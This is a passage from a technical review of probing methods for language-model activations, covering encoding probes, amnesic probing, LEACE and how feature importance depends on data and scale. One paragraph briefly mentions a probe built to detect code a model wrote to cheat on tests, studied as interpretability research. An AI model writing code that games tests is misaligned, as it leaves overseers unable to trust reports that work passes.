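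Comparing one feature across models, as Shen and colleagues prefer, avoids this problem. The lexicon block has the same 100 columns whichever model's activations it predicts, so its size can't explain why its gap is larger in one model than in another. Both blocks contributed more to wav2vec2 after training for speech recognition, as they did to larger versions of wav2vec2 and of HuBERT, a similar speech model. Both also contributed more to BERT than to the speech models, but that comparison is less direct because BERT's activations describe whole words or pieces of words, while those of wav2vec2 describe 25 milliseconds of sound, often only a small part of a word.

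Comparisons across models still have a weakness, because each gap is a fraction of that model's own variance. A feature's share can rise just because variance from other sources shrinks. Speech-recognition training reduced the contribution of speaker identity, which may explain part of the rise for vocabulary and syntax.

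## Grammatical features in constructed sentences and ratings of ordinary words

Syntax and vocabulary are hard to separate in audiobooks and newspaper text because they are correlated in ordinary language. Researchers who generate their own sentences can avoid this by making every combination of features equally common. Those who study ratings of existing words have much less control over these combinations, since the words people use most are also the ones they learn early and know well.

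### Balancing by design

In *Metric-Learning Encoding Models Identify Processing Profiles of Linguistic Features in BERT's Representations*, Jalouzot, Sobczyk and colleagues (2024) wrote grammars to generate sentences and ran the sentences through a 12-layer version of BERT. One set has 522 short sentences such as "He smiles", labelled for nine features. Two sets have 7,680 longer sentences and 14 features each, and a mixed set has 3,120 sentences and 25 features.

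One of the larger sets varies two properties of relative clauses. The attachment site is the noun that the clause describes, either the subject or the object of the main verb. The clause type depends on whether "who" is the subject or the object inside the clause. Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?*, give these examples from a simplified version of the set:

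| Attachment site | "Who" is the subject | "Who" is the object |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the main verb | The woman who sees the girl likes the queen. | The woman who the girl sees likes the queen. |
| Object of the main verb | The woman sees the girl who likes the queen. | The woman likes the girl who the queen sees. |

If all four combinations of attachment site and clause type are equally common, knowing one feature doesn't help predict the other. Jalouzot and colleagues recorded which features differed between each pair of sentences, then measured how strongly these differences were correlated. Strong correlations remained only in the mixed set. In a balanced set, the shared variance is close to zero, so it doesn't need to be divided between the features.

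Balancing only works for features that someone has thought to vary separately. In the examples above, "who" is the third word when the clause describes the subject and the sixth when it describes the object, so a network that recorded only the position of "who" would appear to represent the attachment site.

### Predicting distances from features

A metric-learning encoding model is an encoding probe that predicts the distance between two sentences' activations instead of the activations themselves. Jalouzot and colleagues represented each sentence by the 768 activations of a marker that BERT places before the first word, which can collect information from the whole sentence. For sentences i and j, let Δ be a list with a 1 for each feature in which they differ and a 0 for each feature they share. The predicted distance d is given by

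d(i, j)² = ΔᵀWΔ

where W is a matrix of weights. Training chooses the weights that bring the predicted squared distances as close as possible to the real ones, with a penalty on large weights. The matrix can include weights for combinations of features, but Jalouzot and colleagues set these to zero. The squared distance is then the sum of the weights of the features that differ.

A simplified example compares "He smiles" and "The boy smiled" on only four features: clause type (here, statement or question), subject type (pronoun or noun), tense and subject person. They differ in subject type and tense, so Δ = (0, 1, 1, 0). If the weights were 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, the predicted squared distance would be 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. If the actual squared distance were 0.35, training would slightly raise the weights for subject type and tense, as far as the other pairs allowed. Each weight is roughly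 the square of how far the activations move when that feature changes.

A feature's importance can be measured by shuffling its values and seeing how much worse the predictions become. But MCML (2025), a machine-learning research centre in Munich, warns that this can wrongly highlight features that are merely correlated with others. In the constructed example x = W, only the word group W determines x, but ridge regression gave the grammatical category G a coefficient of 0.14. Shuffling G therefore raises the squared error by about 0.04, or 4% of the variance of x.

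Jalouzot and colleagues used conditional permutation, which predicts the feature from all the others and shuffles only the part it can't predict. In the example, the predictable part of G is 0.8W, so the method shuffles only G − 0.8W. The average error stays the same because G provides no information about x once W is known, so G's importance is correctly 0. Like an ablation gap, this measure leaves out whatever a feature shares with the others.

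### Perfect decoding and unequal importance

In the short sentences, a linear probe decoded each of the four leading features perfectly from every layer. But their importance differed so much that Jalouzot and colleagues plotted it on a logarithmic scale. Clause type came first, followed by subject type, tense and subject person. Tense was most important at layer 5. Subject person had no statistically significant importance before layer 7, even though the probe could decode it perfectly from layer 1.

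Every score was at its maximum, so correcting for chance cannot rank the features. Correlation does not explain the perfect scores either, since these features were largely uncorrelated. Jalouzot and colleagues suggest that the entire sentence, and therefore every feature, may be recoverable from the activations. The task was also fairly easy, because the same grammar generated the training and test sentences.

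Attachment site shows the same contrast within a single feature. In a conference abstract with the same title as the earlier paper, Jalouzot, Sobczyk and colleagues (2025) report near-perfect decoding of attachment site in all layers, but its importance was negligible in the early layers and rose more than a thousandfold at layer 5. They used plain shuffling, but this should matter little when the features are balanced. The probe may have relied on a small trace in the early layers, such as the position of "who".

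The thousandfold rise in importance probably came from a much smaller change in the activations. In the 2024 method, importance grows with the square of a feature's weight, and the weight is itself a squared distance. If the overall variation in distances stayed the same, a thousandfold rise would require a weight about 32 times larger, so the activations would move about six times as far when the attachment site changed.

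Two checks support the results for BERT. Jalouzot and colleagues repeated the analysis on 25 other copies of BERT, trained from different random starting weights, and the four features of the short sentences came out in the same order every time. In an untrained copy, importance stayed largely constant across layers, so the changes at layers 5 and 7 come from training. However, both checks used the same sentences.

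### How the sentences affect the ranking

A feature can explain differences between sentences only if it varies among them. Suppose two independent binary features have weights of 0.3 and 0.2, and both values of each feature are equally common. Half of all sentence pairs then differ in each feature, so the first contributes 0.3² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0225 to the variance of the squared distances, and the second contributes 0.2² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.01.

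If one value of the first feature occurs in only 5% of sentences, only 9.5% of pairs differ in it, and its contribution falls to 0.3² × 0.095 × 0.905 = 0.0077. The second feature then ranks higher, although the network and both weights have not changed. A balanced set gives each two-valued feature the frequency that maximises its contribution, which may be far from its frequency in ordinary text. Questions, for instance, are much rarer than statements in most writing.

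The size of the differences also matters. *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?* treats word frequency as a graded feature and measures the distance between two words as the difference between their frequencies on a logarithmic scale. Its nouns range from 4.86 to 5.82 on this scale, so the most common is only about nine times as frequent as the rarest. A low importance for noun frequency in these sentences would therefore be weak evidence of its importance in a text that also contained rare nouns.

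BERT's results vary between sets of sentences. Subject number (singular or plural) was not among the four leading features in the short sentences, but in the relative-clause sentences it came first at layer 7, ahead of attachment site and the choice of verb. In the other set of 7,680 sentences, the choice of verb came before attachment site at layer 8. Clause type, which led in the short sentences, could not contribute in the relative-clause set because that set contains no questions.

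The ranking also depends on which activations represent a sentence. *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?* compares 43 language models using the activations at each sentence's final full stop. The researchers also tried joining the activations of all the words and punctuation marks into one long list, but abandoned this because the distances then mostly reflected which particular words occurred. Both sets of activations come from the same network, so anyone claiming that one feature dominates a layer has to specify which activations they mean.

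Comparing one feature across models is safer because every model can be given the same sentences. The type of relative clause was the most important feature at layer 14 of Pythia-6.9B and layer 21 of Mamba-790M, two models with different architectures, but had little importance at layer 16 of Qwen3-4B. The choice of sentences cannot by itself explain that difference. But a feature's importance is also limited by how well all the features together predict the distances. The rank correlation between predicted and real distances was 0.5 to 0.7 in the middle layers and about 0.2 in early and late ones, which may explain part of any peak in importance in the middle layers.

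### Ratings of ordinary words

Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, trained linear probes to predict 58 features of English words, including how often a word occurs, how familiar it is, the age at which people learn it and how pleasant they find it. They tested ten language models, from BERT-large to Qwen3-32B. In one version, they averaged each word's activations over 50 sentences containing it.

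They scored each probe by its selectivity, here its R² on the real ratings minus its R² on shuffled ratings. The shuffled R² ranged from −0.58 to −0.01. It was negative because a probe fitted to shuffled ratings predicts new words less well than the average rating does. Subtracting a negative R² raises the score. A probe with an R² of 0.4 on real ratings and −0.3 on shuffled ones has a selectivity of 0.7, and part of that comes from how badly the probe overfits.

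Which layer looks best depends on the measure. In the five encoder models, which, like BERT, use the context on both sides of a word, 30% of the best layers were in the last fifth of the model when Tikhomirova and Wulff used R², but only 7% were when they used selectivity.

Shuffling also can't show whether a probe relies on a correlated feature. If a layer encodes only word frequency, a probe can still predict familiarity to the extent that the two are correlated. Shuffling the familiarity ratings destroys their correlation with frequency, so selectivity stays high and the layer appears to encode familiarity specifically.

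Tikhomirova and Wulff don't rank features by how high their selectivity is. They rank them by depth, using the centre of each feature's profile across the layers:

centre = Σ (ℓ/L) sₗ / Σ sₗ

where L is the number of layers and sₗ is the selectivity at layer ℓ minus the lowest selectivity at any layer. If a feature has selectivities of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5 in a four-layer network, the values of s are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0, and the centre is (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.2) / 0.3 = 0.67. A feature with selectivities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 has the same centre. This avoids comparing the heights of scores for different features, but it also means that the ranking contains no information about how much of the activations each feature accounts for.

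Frequency and similar features had earlier centres than pleasantness and concreteness. With activations averaged over sentences, the rank correlation between any two models' orderings was above 0.3, and it reached more than 0.7 between models of the same type. The order is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one model, but correlated ratings could also explain the agreement, since they would produce similar profiles in every model.

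Tikhomirova and Wulff acknowledge that frequency, familiarity and age of acquisition are correlated, and that their analysis doesn't fully disentangle them. They therefore take the results to show how accessible correlated dimensions of meaning are relative to each other, and do not claim that the models have sharply separate components for each. They still argue that the order implies meaningful differences between categories of features, which seems reasonable for frequency and pleasantness but much less so for frequency and familiarity.

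Even the categories overlap. Ten of the 58 features are word frequencies from different collections of text. Five others count how many documents or passages contain the word. These counts are closely related to frequency but are categorized as semantic diversity. One measure of age of acquisition has its own category, and another is listed under familiarity.

Even an encoding probe with all 58 features could not determine how to divide the variance that frequency shares with familiarity. One could instead choose words that go against the usual correlation between features, such as "dragon", which children learn early although it is fairly rare, and "mortgage", which people learn later although it is more common. There are probably too few such words to train a good probe, and the results might not apply to other words.

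### Testing across corpora

When researchers can't balance the features, they can test a probe on data where the correlations are likely to be different. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) did this in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, using probes that predict how well people write in a language they are learning. The 6,049 texts came from nine corpora in seven languages, and each text was labelled with a level on the European scale from A1 (beginner) to C2. They merged the top two levels, C1 and C2, because nearly all the C2 texts came from two corpora.

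They trained five types of probe on the activations of seven models. In one test, the probes learned from 80% of the texts and predicted the levels of the rest. In the other, they learned from eight corpora and predicted the levels in the ninth. The score, quadratic weighted kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement by chance, and it penalises an error by the square of the number of levels. These are the averages over the five probes, each at its best layer:

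| Model | Same corpora | New corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.684 | 0.427 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.705 | 0.452 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.712 | 0.453 |
| Gemma, 0.3 billion | 0.580 | 0.404 |
| E5-Large, 0.6 billion | 0.649 | 0.481 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.625 | 0.414 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 0.635 | 0.427 |
| Baseline without activations | 0.446 | 0.336 |

The baseline uses only the length of the text and the average lengths of its sentences and words. At their best layers, the probes still beat it on a new corpus, although their average lead fell by about half. Averaged over all the layers tested, the probes scored about 0.59 on the corpora they were trained on and 0.36, barely above the baseline, on a new one. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that probing isn't a reliable way to find a measure of proficiency that works across languages. They suspect the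 probes learned properties of each corpus, such as its language and topics.

The labels make this plausible. Of the 806 Italian texts, 775 are at levels A2 or B1, while 487 of the 488 texts in one English corpus are at B1 or above. If we gave every text the average level of its corpus, rounded to a whole level, the score over all the texts would be about 0.23. A probe could therefore raise its score somewhat by recognising the corpus, even without information about how well a text was written.

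A new corpus can expose this kind of confound by changing the correlation. Suppose a network records only an essay's topic, and in one corpus the topic matches the level 90% of the time because advanced learners get harder questions. A probe for level would be 90% accurate there. In a second corpus, where every learner can choose any topic, the same probe would be 50% accurate.

But a network that records the level perfectly could produce the same drop. Let L be −1 for beginners and +1 for advanced learners. In the first corpus the activation is x = L, and in the second it is x = L + 3 because the texts are in another language. A probe that learned from the first corpus to predict "advanced" whenever x is above 0 would label every text in the second corpus "advanced" and be right half the time. After retraining on the second corpus, it would be right every time. The drop shows only that the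 probe's rule did not transfer, which could happen with either network.

In the proficiency study, the language can change with the corpus. Holding out the Estonian texts removes all Estonian from the training data. The labels may also change meaning, since some corpora use the average of three raters, one converts rankings by 37 judges into levels, and one records the level of the course the learner attended. The same essay could be B1 in one corpus and B2 in another, and that difference would count as an error even for a perfect probe.

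The score is lower for corpora with a narrow range of levels. If a probe's errors had a variance of 0.5 and were independent of the true level, its score would be about 0.83 over the full collection but 0.57 on the Italian texts. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan averaged the results from each held-out corpus, so part of the drop could come from testing on narrower ranges.

This complicates their observation that the Arabic and Estonian corpora scored lowest in the final layer of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. They are the study's only non-Indo-European languages, so the model may represent proficiency differently in them. But 191 of the 209 Arabic texts are at B1 or B2, which would lower the score in any language. The Estonian texts cover a wider range, but their corpus doesn't specify how the raters chose the levels.

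A change of topic alone may not make a probe fail. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan cite another project in which probes scored about 0.67 when grading essays on questions they had not been trained on, without a comparable drop. Those essays all came from similar groups of American students. The two projects differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but the comparison suggests that language or rating standards could matter more than topic.

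Success on a new corpus wouldn't rule out a confound either, because the same correlation may hold in both corpora. Better learners tend to write longer texts in many settings, which is presumably why a baseline that uses only lengths still scored 0.336 on new corpora. To find out which difference between corpora causes a failure, researchers would have to vary one at a time, for instance by giving learners at every level the same questions and having the same people rate all the answers.

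## Removing a feature and measuring what the model loses

A feature's share of the variance depends on how one scales the activations, and it doesn't show whether the network uses the feature. Researchers can also compare features on a common scale by removing one at a time from the activations and measuring how much worse the model gets at its task. The drop in performance has the same unit for every feature, such as percentage points of accuracy in predicting words.

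### Features the task does not need

Probes can find features that a network doesn't need for its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* using natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. From a dataset of 392,702 sentence pairs, they selected the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varies in these pairs, so it can't help with the task.

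They trained several small networks on the selected pairs, and the same kinds of network on a random sample of equal size in which tense varied. They then trained probes for tense on the sentence vectors of both. They repeated this with pairs whose subjects were all singular, and with pairs whose objects were all singular. One type of network gave these accuracies, against a baseline of 50%:

| Feature | Feature varied in training | Feature constant in training |
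|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Much of this accuracy came from the word vectors the networks started with, which other researchers had trained on other text. When this type of network started from random word vectors instead, its accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4% on the full dataset. Whether tense had varied in training made little difference, even with random vectors.

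Some sentences in other tenses probably remained in the selection, because the software that labelled the tenses agreed with the labels in the probing data only 89% of the time. Ravichander and colleagues avoided this problem with an artificial task, in which a network had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. Probes could detect the "c" well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task. Smaller networks retained less of this information, which suggests that a network with spare capacity may keep a feature simply because nothing in training removes it.

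### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested more directly whether a model uses a feature. They trained a linear probe for the feature and then changed the activations so that the probe's weighted sums were always zero. For a probe with a single list of weights w, the activations h become

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

where w·h is the probe's weighted sum. If w = (3, 4) and h = (2, 1), then w·h is 10 and w·w is 25, so h′ = (2, 1) − 0.4 × (3, 4) = (0.8, −0.6). The weighted sum of h′ is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. This deletes one direction from the activations and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged.

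A probe with 12 classes has 12 lists of weights, so one removal can delete up to 12 directions. A new probe may still find the feature in the remaining directions, so Elazar and colleagues repeated the procedure until a new linear probe's accuracy was within one point of the majority baseline. They applied this to the last layer of a BERT model with 768 activations per word, then had the model predict each word from the changed activations. The input included the word BERT had to predict, so its accuracy was about 94% before any removal.

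Deleting hundreds of directions would harm a model whatever they contained. As a control, Elazar and colleagues deleted the same number of random directions:

| Feature | Probe accuracy | Majority baseline | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
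| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Elazar and colleagues found no significant rank correlation between probe accuracy and damage (p = 0.87) and concluded that a high probing score doesn't imply that the model uses the information. The missing correlation is weak evidence for this. If we rescale each accuracy so that its majority baseline is 0 and perfect accuracy is 1, named entities drop from the highest score to the lowest and the rank correlation between score and damage becomes 0.6, though six features are too few to establish either result.

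The phrase boundaries are better evidence, because a probe can predict them far above the baseline, yet removing them didn't harm word prediction. But even this result depends on the task. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word from BERT, so that it had to predict it from the context, removing the ends of phrases lowered its accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while random deletion lowered it only to 57.3%.

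The table also doesn't give a clear ranking of the features. Removing dependency labels caused the greatest loss, but it deleted nearly all of BERT's directions, and deleting as many at random was almost as harmful. The loss from removing dependency labels was 5 points greater than the loss from random deletion, while for the 45 parts of speech the difference was 44 points. Elazar and colleagues decline to rank the features because the procedure deletes a different number of directions for each.

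The method can also show which predictions depend most on a single feature. When BERT had to predict a hidden word, removing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered its accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In the sentences that Elazar and colleagues inspected, BERT's prediction changed from "and" to "rotate" and from "a" to "final". This makes sense if BERT uses part of speech mainly to determine when to choose from the small set of grammatical words.

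Removal is less informative about where a network processes a feature. Ivanova and colleagues point out that removing part of speech from an early layer would harm the model even if the processing happened several layers later. In Elazar and colleagues' experiments, BERT was most sensitive to the removal of part of speech at layer 11 when the word was visible, and at layer 12 and around layer 3 when it was masked.

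### Damage to correlated features

Removing a feature also removes whatever the probe used to predict it, including correlated features. In the constructed example x = W, the grammatical category G agrees with the word group W for 90% of words but contributes nothing to the activation. A linear probe can still predict G from x, and x has only one dimension, so removing G replaces x with a constant. A model that has to output W then falls from 100% accuracy to 50%, and removing W causes the same drop. The two features therefore have equal effects on behaviour, even though their ablation gaps were 0.36 for W and 0 for G.

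The random control wouldn't reveal the mistake. Suppose the layer had 99 more activations unrelated to either feature. Deleting one random direction would then barely affect x, so the loss from removing G would look specific to G.

Elazar and colleagues knew that removing a feature, such as a word's grammatical role, might affect correlated features, such as its position in the sentence, so they added a second control. They gave the correct labels back to the model as extra inputs, retrained its last step and checked whether its accuracy recovered. It recovered fully for the 12 parts of speech but only to 74% for dependency labels. In the constructed example, giving back G would restore the accuracy for W to 90%. A researcher might well conclude that G accounts for 40 of the 50 points, although the model never used G.

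A probe can use correlated features even when the feature under study has its own activation that predicts it perfectly. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* for probes that maximise the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest examples. If another activation also separates these nearest examples correctly, using it widens the margin, so the probe gives it some weight.

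They illustrate this with a model that predicts people's professions, from which a researcher wants to remove gender. Say the first activation depends on gender and the second only on profession, and the data has four equally common cases:

| Gender | Profession | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | (1, 1) |
| +1 | −1 | (3, −1) |
| −1 | −1 | (−1, −1) |
| −1 | +1 | (−3, 1) |

The sign of the first activation always gives the gender, with a margin of 1, but the sign of the sum of both activations also gives it, with a larger margin of √2, so the probe uses the sum. Deleting that direction turns (a, b) into ((a − b)/2, (b − a)/2). The cases (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both become (0, 0), so a model that reads profession from the second activation can no longer tell them apart and loses accuracy, even though it never used gender. This happens because gender and profession go together in the two cases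 nearest the boundary, although they are uncorrelated over all four cases.

Kumar and colleagues also prove that repeated projection can destroy all the information in the activations. To see how often such damage occurs in practice, they trained classifiers that should not have learned to use a given feature, because it had the same value in all their training examples. One classifier predicted whether one sentence contradicts another, and the feature was the presence of words such as "never". Two others classified tweets, with the author's gender or race as the feature. A fourth detected number words in artificial text, with sentence length as the feature.

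The accuracy of the classifier for contradictions fell to chance whenever the data used for removal contained a correlation between the feature and the task. The accuracy of the classifiers for tweets fell below 60%. In the artificial text, accuracy fell to chance even without a correlation, and it fell faster when the correlation was stronger. If removal had affected only the intended feature, these classifiers would have kept their accuracy.

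Stopping the removal early isn't a safe solution. In the artificial text, when the two labels agreed for 80% of examples, accuracy began to drop at about the seventh removal step. By then, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal. The procedure had mixed length into the activations the classifier relied on. Kumar and colleagues conclude that amnesic probing can make a model appear to use a feature that it doesn't use.

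### Removing as little as possible

Some of this damage comes from deleting more than necessary. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) gives a formula for removing a feature from the reach of linear probes with the smallest average squared change to the activations, among all methods that multiply them by a matrix and add a constant. The paper proves that, for all the usual (convex) training losses, no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant prediction if and only if the average activations are the same for every class. This condition is equivalent to zero covariance between every activation and every label.

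For a feature with two values, LEACE can be written as

r(x) = x − p ẑ

where ẑ is the output of the best least-squares probe, measured from its average, and p is the pattern that Haufe and colleagues derived, which describes how strongly each activation varies with that output. As *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes, LEACE then removes at most one direction.

In the example with gender and profession, the best probe is half the sum of the two activations, which equals gender exactly. The pattern is (2, 0), because the second activation has no covariance with gender. LEACE therefore subtracts 2 from the first activation for one gender and adds 2 for the other, leaving the second activation unchanged. The two genders then have identical activations, and the model that predicts profession loses no accuracy.

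When Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time, repeated projection deleted 360 directions and LEACE deleted 17. Repeated projection did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE had only a mild effect before layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. The layer at which part of speech seems to matter most therefore depends on the removal method.

So does the ranking of features. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of Elazar and colleagues' experiments with both methods. These are the accuracies in predicting words, which started at 94.1%:

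| Feature | Repeated projection | Random control | LEACE | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

With repeated projection, random deletion did more harm than targeted deletion for two of the three features. For the 45 parts of speech, this contradicts Elazar and colleagues' result, probably because the procedure ran longer and deleted more directions. With LEACE, the random controls did almost no harm, so the losses are much easier to attribute to the directions it removed. Removing the 45 parts of speech lowered performance by 23 points, dependency labels by 7, and the 12 parts of speech by 4.

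These losses still overlap. The 45 classes subdivide the 12, for example by labeling singular and plural nouns separately. Removing the finer labels must also remove most of the coarser ones, so the loss of 23 points presumably includes most of the loss of 4. Dependency labels also correlate with part of speech, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the 7-point loss from removing them comes from that correlation.

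The size of the loss also depends on the method used to remove the feature. Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B and measured its error in predicting text. The error rose from 0.69 bits per byte to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with an older method, while random deletion had no measurable effect. Both LEACE and the older method prevent linear probes from detecting part of speech. The researchers note that they would have overestimated the importance of part of speech if they had used only the older method.

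LEACE can also lead researchers to underestimate how much a model relies on a feature. It removes only what a linear probe can find, so later layers, which are nonlinear, may recover the feature from what remains. Elazar and colleagues saw signs of this recovery with their own method. After they removed information about the 12 parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can block every nonlinear probe without destroying other information, unless researchers know in detail how the data were generated.

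Even a perfect linear method can't separate features that share a direction. When x = W, the covariance between x and G is 0.8. Multiplying x by a changes the covariance to 0.8a, which is zero only if a is zero, so LEACE also replaces x with a constant. A later method, SPLINCE, removes one feature while keeping the covariance between the activations and the task label, which is impossible here because a would have to be both 0 and 1.

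In a layer with hundreds of activations, removing one feature may leave a correlated feature encoded in other directions. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies, in which some professions were far more common among women than others. A classifier's accuracy in predicting the profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. LEACE may therefore leave a correlated feature largely intact in practice, but researchers have to check this for each pair of features.

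### The parts of a probe that affect behaviour

A probe's direction may combine parts the model relies on with parts that only help the probe. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tried to separate these parts in a probe for whether a statement is true. They gave the language model Gemma 2 9B factual statements and told it to answer incorrectly, with "False" for true statements and "True" for false ones. The probe used the activations at layer 20 and distinguished true from false statements almost perfectly.

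Tiwari and colleagues split the probe's direction into parts using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates each list of activations as a sum of a few directions, or components, from a fixed set of 16,384. They ranked the components by how closely each one's direction aligns with the probe's weights, and separately by how much a small change in the component would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". Only 2 of the top 16 components and 22 of the top 200 appeared in both rankings, although random rankings would share even fewer on average (0.02 and 2.4).

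Tiwari and colleagues then subtracted groups of 16 components from the activations and counted how often the model's answer changed. Removing components near the top of both rankings changed 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for components ranked highly only for the probe and 1% for random ones. The probe's own output, however, shifted more when they removed the probe-only components (24%) than the shared ones (5%). When they chose the components on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, using slightly larger groups, the gap in changed answers narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%.

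The contrast also depends on how one decides which components the probe uses. Choosing them by alignment with the probe's weights ignores how active each component is, the same mistake as reading contributions off the weights. Tiwari and colleagues also selected 16 components by their contribution to the probe's output. Removing these changed 17.6% of the answers, more than removing the shared group did and nearly as many as removing the probe's whole direction (18.1%). The components that contribute most to the probe's output therefore affect the model's answers, at least for this probe.

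It is less clear whether the affected behaviour concerns truth. In one test with 800 statements, the model initially answered "True" to 710 and "False" to 90. Removing the shared components changed 86 of the "True" answers (12%) and 4 of the "False" answers (4%). Tiwari and colleagues take the consistent direction of these changes as a sign that the components control the answer, but the difference in counts is partly due to there being few "False" answers to change. The components might carry information about truth, a general tendency to answer "True", or both, and removing them can't distinguish these possibilities.

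The results come mainly from one model and one layer. When Tiwari and colleagues tried a second probe, which detects code written to cheat on tests, the autoencoder's components captured only 26% of the probe's signal, too little for the same analysis.

### Behaviour as a common scale

Measuring the loss of accuracy avoids the main weakness of measuring shares of variance, which is that they depend on scale. If we rescaled B's activation in the constructed example and adjusted the next layer's weight to match, removing B with LEACE would lower accuracy by the same amount as before, because LEACE's formula adapts to the scale of each activation. Removing a feature that accounts for a lot of variance but doesn't affect the output would not lower accuracy.

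The scale therefore measures how much the model uses a feature, but only for the chosen task, and it also attributes to that feature the losses from removing its correlates. Researchers can reduce this error if they know which correlated feature to protect. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* contrasts LEACE's condition, which applies to all the data at once, with one that applies separately within each value of the task label. In x = W, where W is the task label, x is +1 for one group of words and −1 for the other, regardless of G. Within each group, x contains no information about G, so the second condition leaves x unchanged and the loss attributed to G is correctly zero. If nobody had recorded W, the loss attributed to G would still be 50 points.

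## Easy and hard features that a network computes equally well

Features that matter equally to a network's output can explain very different shares of a layer's variance. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks on artificial tasks with several independent features, each of which determined exactly one output. The networks learned all the features, but some explained far more of the variance than others.

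### Two features in the same layer

The simplest network received a list of inputs, each 0 or 1, and had two outputs. One had to repeat an input, a. The other depended on four different inputs, b, c, d and e, and had to be 1 if their sum was odd and 0 if it was even:

easy feature = a

hard feature = (b + c + d + e) mod 2

where "mod 2" means the remainder after division by 2. The remaining inputs were random and irrelevant. The second feature is hard because none of its four inputs helps to predict it alone. Whatever the value of b, odd and even sums are equally likely.

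After training, the network computed both features correctly on all the held-out examples. Each output was based on a weighted sum of the 64 activations in the last hidden layer, so a linear probe on this layer could decode both features perfectly.

The researchers then used linear regression to predict the 64 activations from each feature. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to the first paper, reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only around 5%. Since the features are independent, they share no variance, so these figures are also their ablation gaps. Anyone who measured importance by ablation gaps would conclude that the easy feature matters about ten times as much, although each feature determines one of the two outputs.

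The output layer can compensate for the difference, just as the next layer could undo the rescaling of B's activation in the constructed example. If a feature has a tenth of the variance, the average activations for its two values are about a third as far apart (1/√10 ≈ 0.32), so output weights about three times as large are enough.

Lampinen and colleagues also checked that the network uses what they had found with the regressions. They took the difference between the activations predicted for the two values of a feature, then shifted the network's activations by a positive or negative multiple of that difference. Doing this for the easy feature could reverse the network's answer about that feature on every test example without changing any answer about the hard one. The same procedure worked for the hard feature, except that extremely large shifts also affected answers about the easy one.

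Looking at individual units would also have given the misleading impression that the easy feature dominates. Most of the 64 units responded to the easy feature, and even those that carried information about the hard feature tended to vary more with the easy one. A researcher who labelled each unit with the feature that explained most of its variance would have assigned few units to the hard feature.

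### Why the easy feature explains more

Learning order accounts for some of the difference. The network learned the easy feature almost at once. This isn't surprising, because a linear probe could already predict that feature with at least 98% accuracy from the last hidden layer of an untrained network. The variance explained by the easy feature kept growing long afterwards, especially while the network was improving fastest on the hard feature. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard feature first and added the easy one later, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still explained more variance.

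The other reason is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways, and the intermediate results may not correlate with the feature itself. For example, a network could first count how many of b, c, d and e are 1, store the count in one activation, and then check whether it is odd. The count averages 2 whether it is odd or even, so a regression of this activation on the hard feature explains none of the activation's variance, even though the network may need the count to compute the feature.

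To capture such intermediate results, the researchers replaced the hard feature in the regression with one column for each combination of its inputs. Four binary inputs give 16 columns, and a linear regression on these can represent any function of the inputs, including the count. When the network had learned both features at the same time, the easy one still explained much more variance. When it had learned the hard one first, the gap disappeared, and in some cases the hard feature's inputs explained slightly more.

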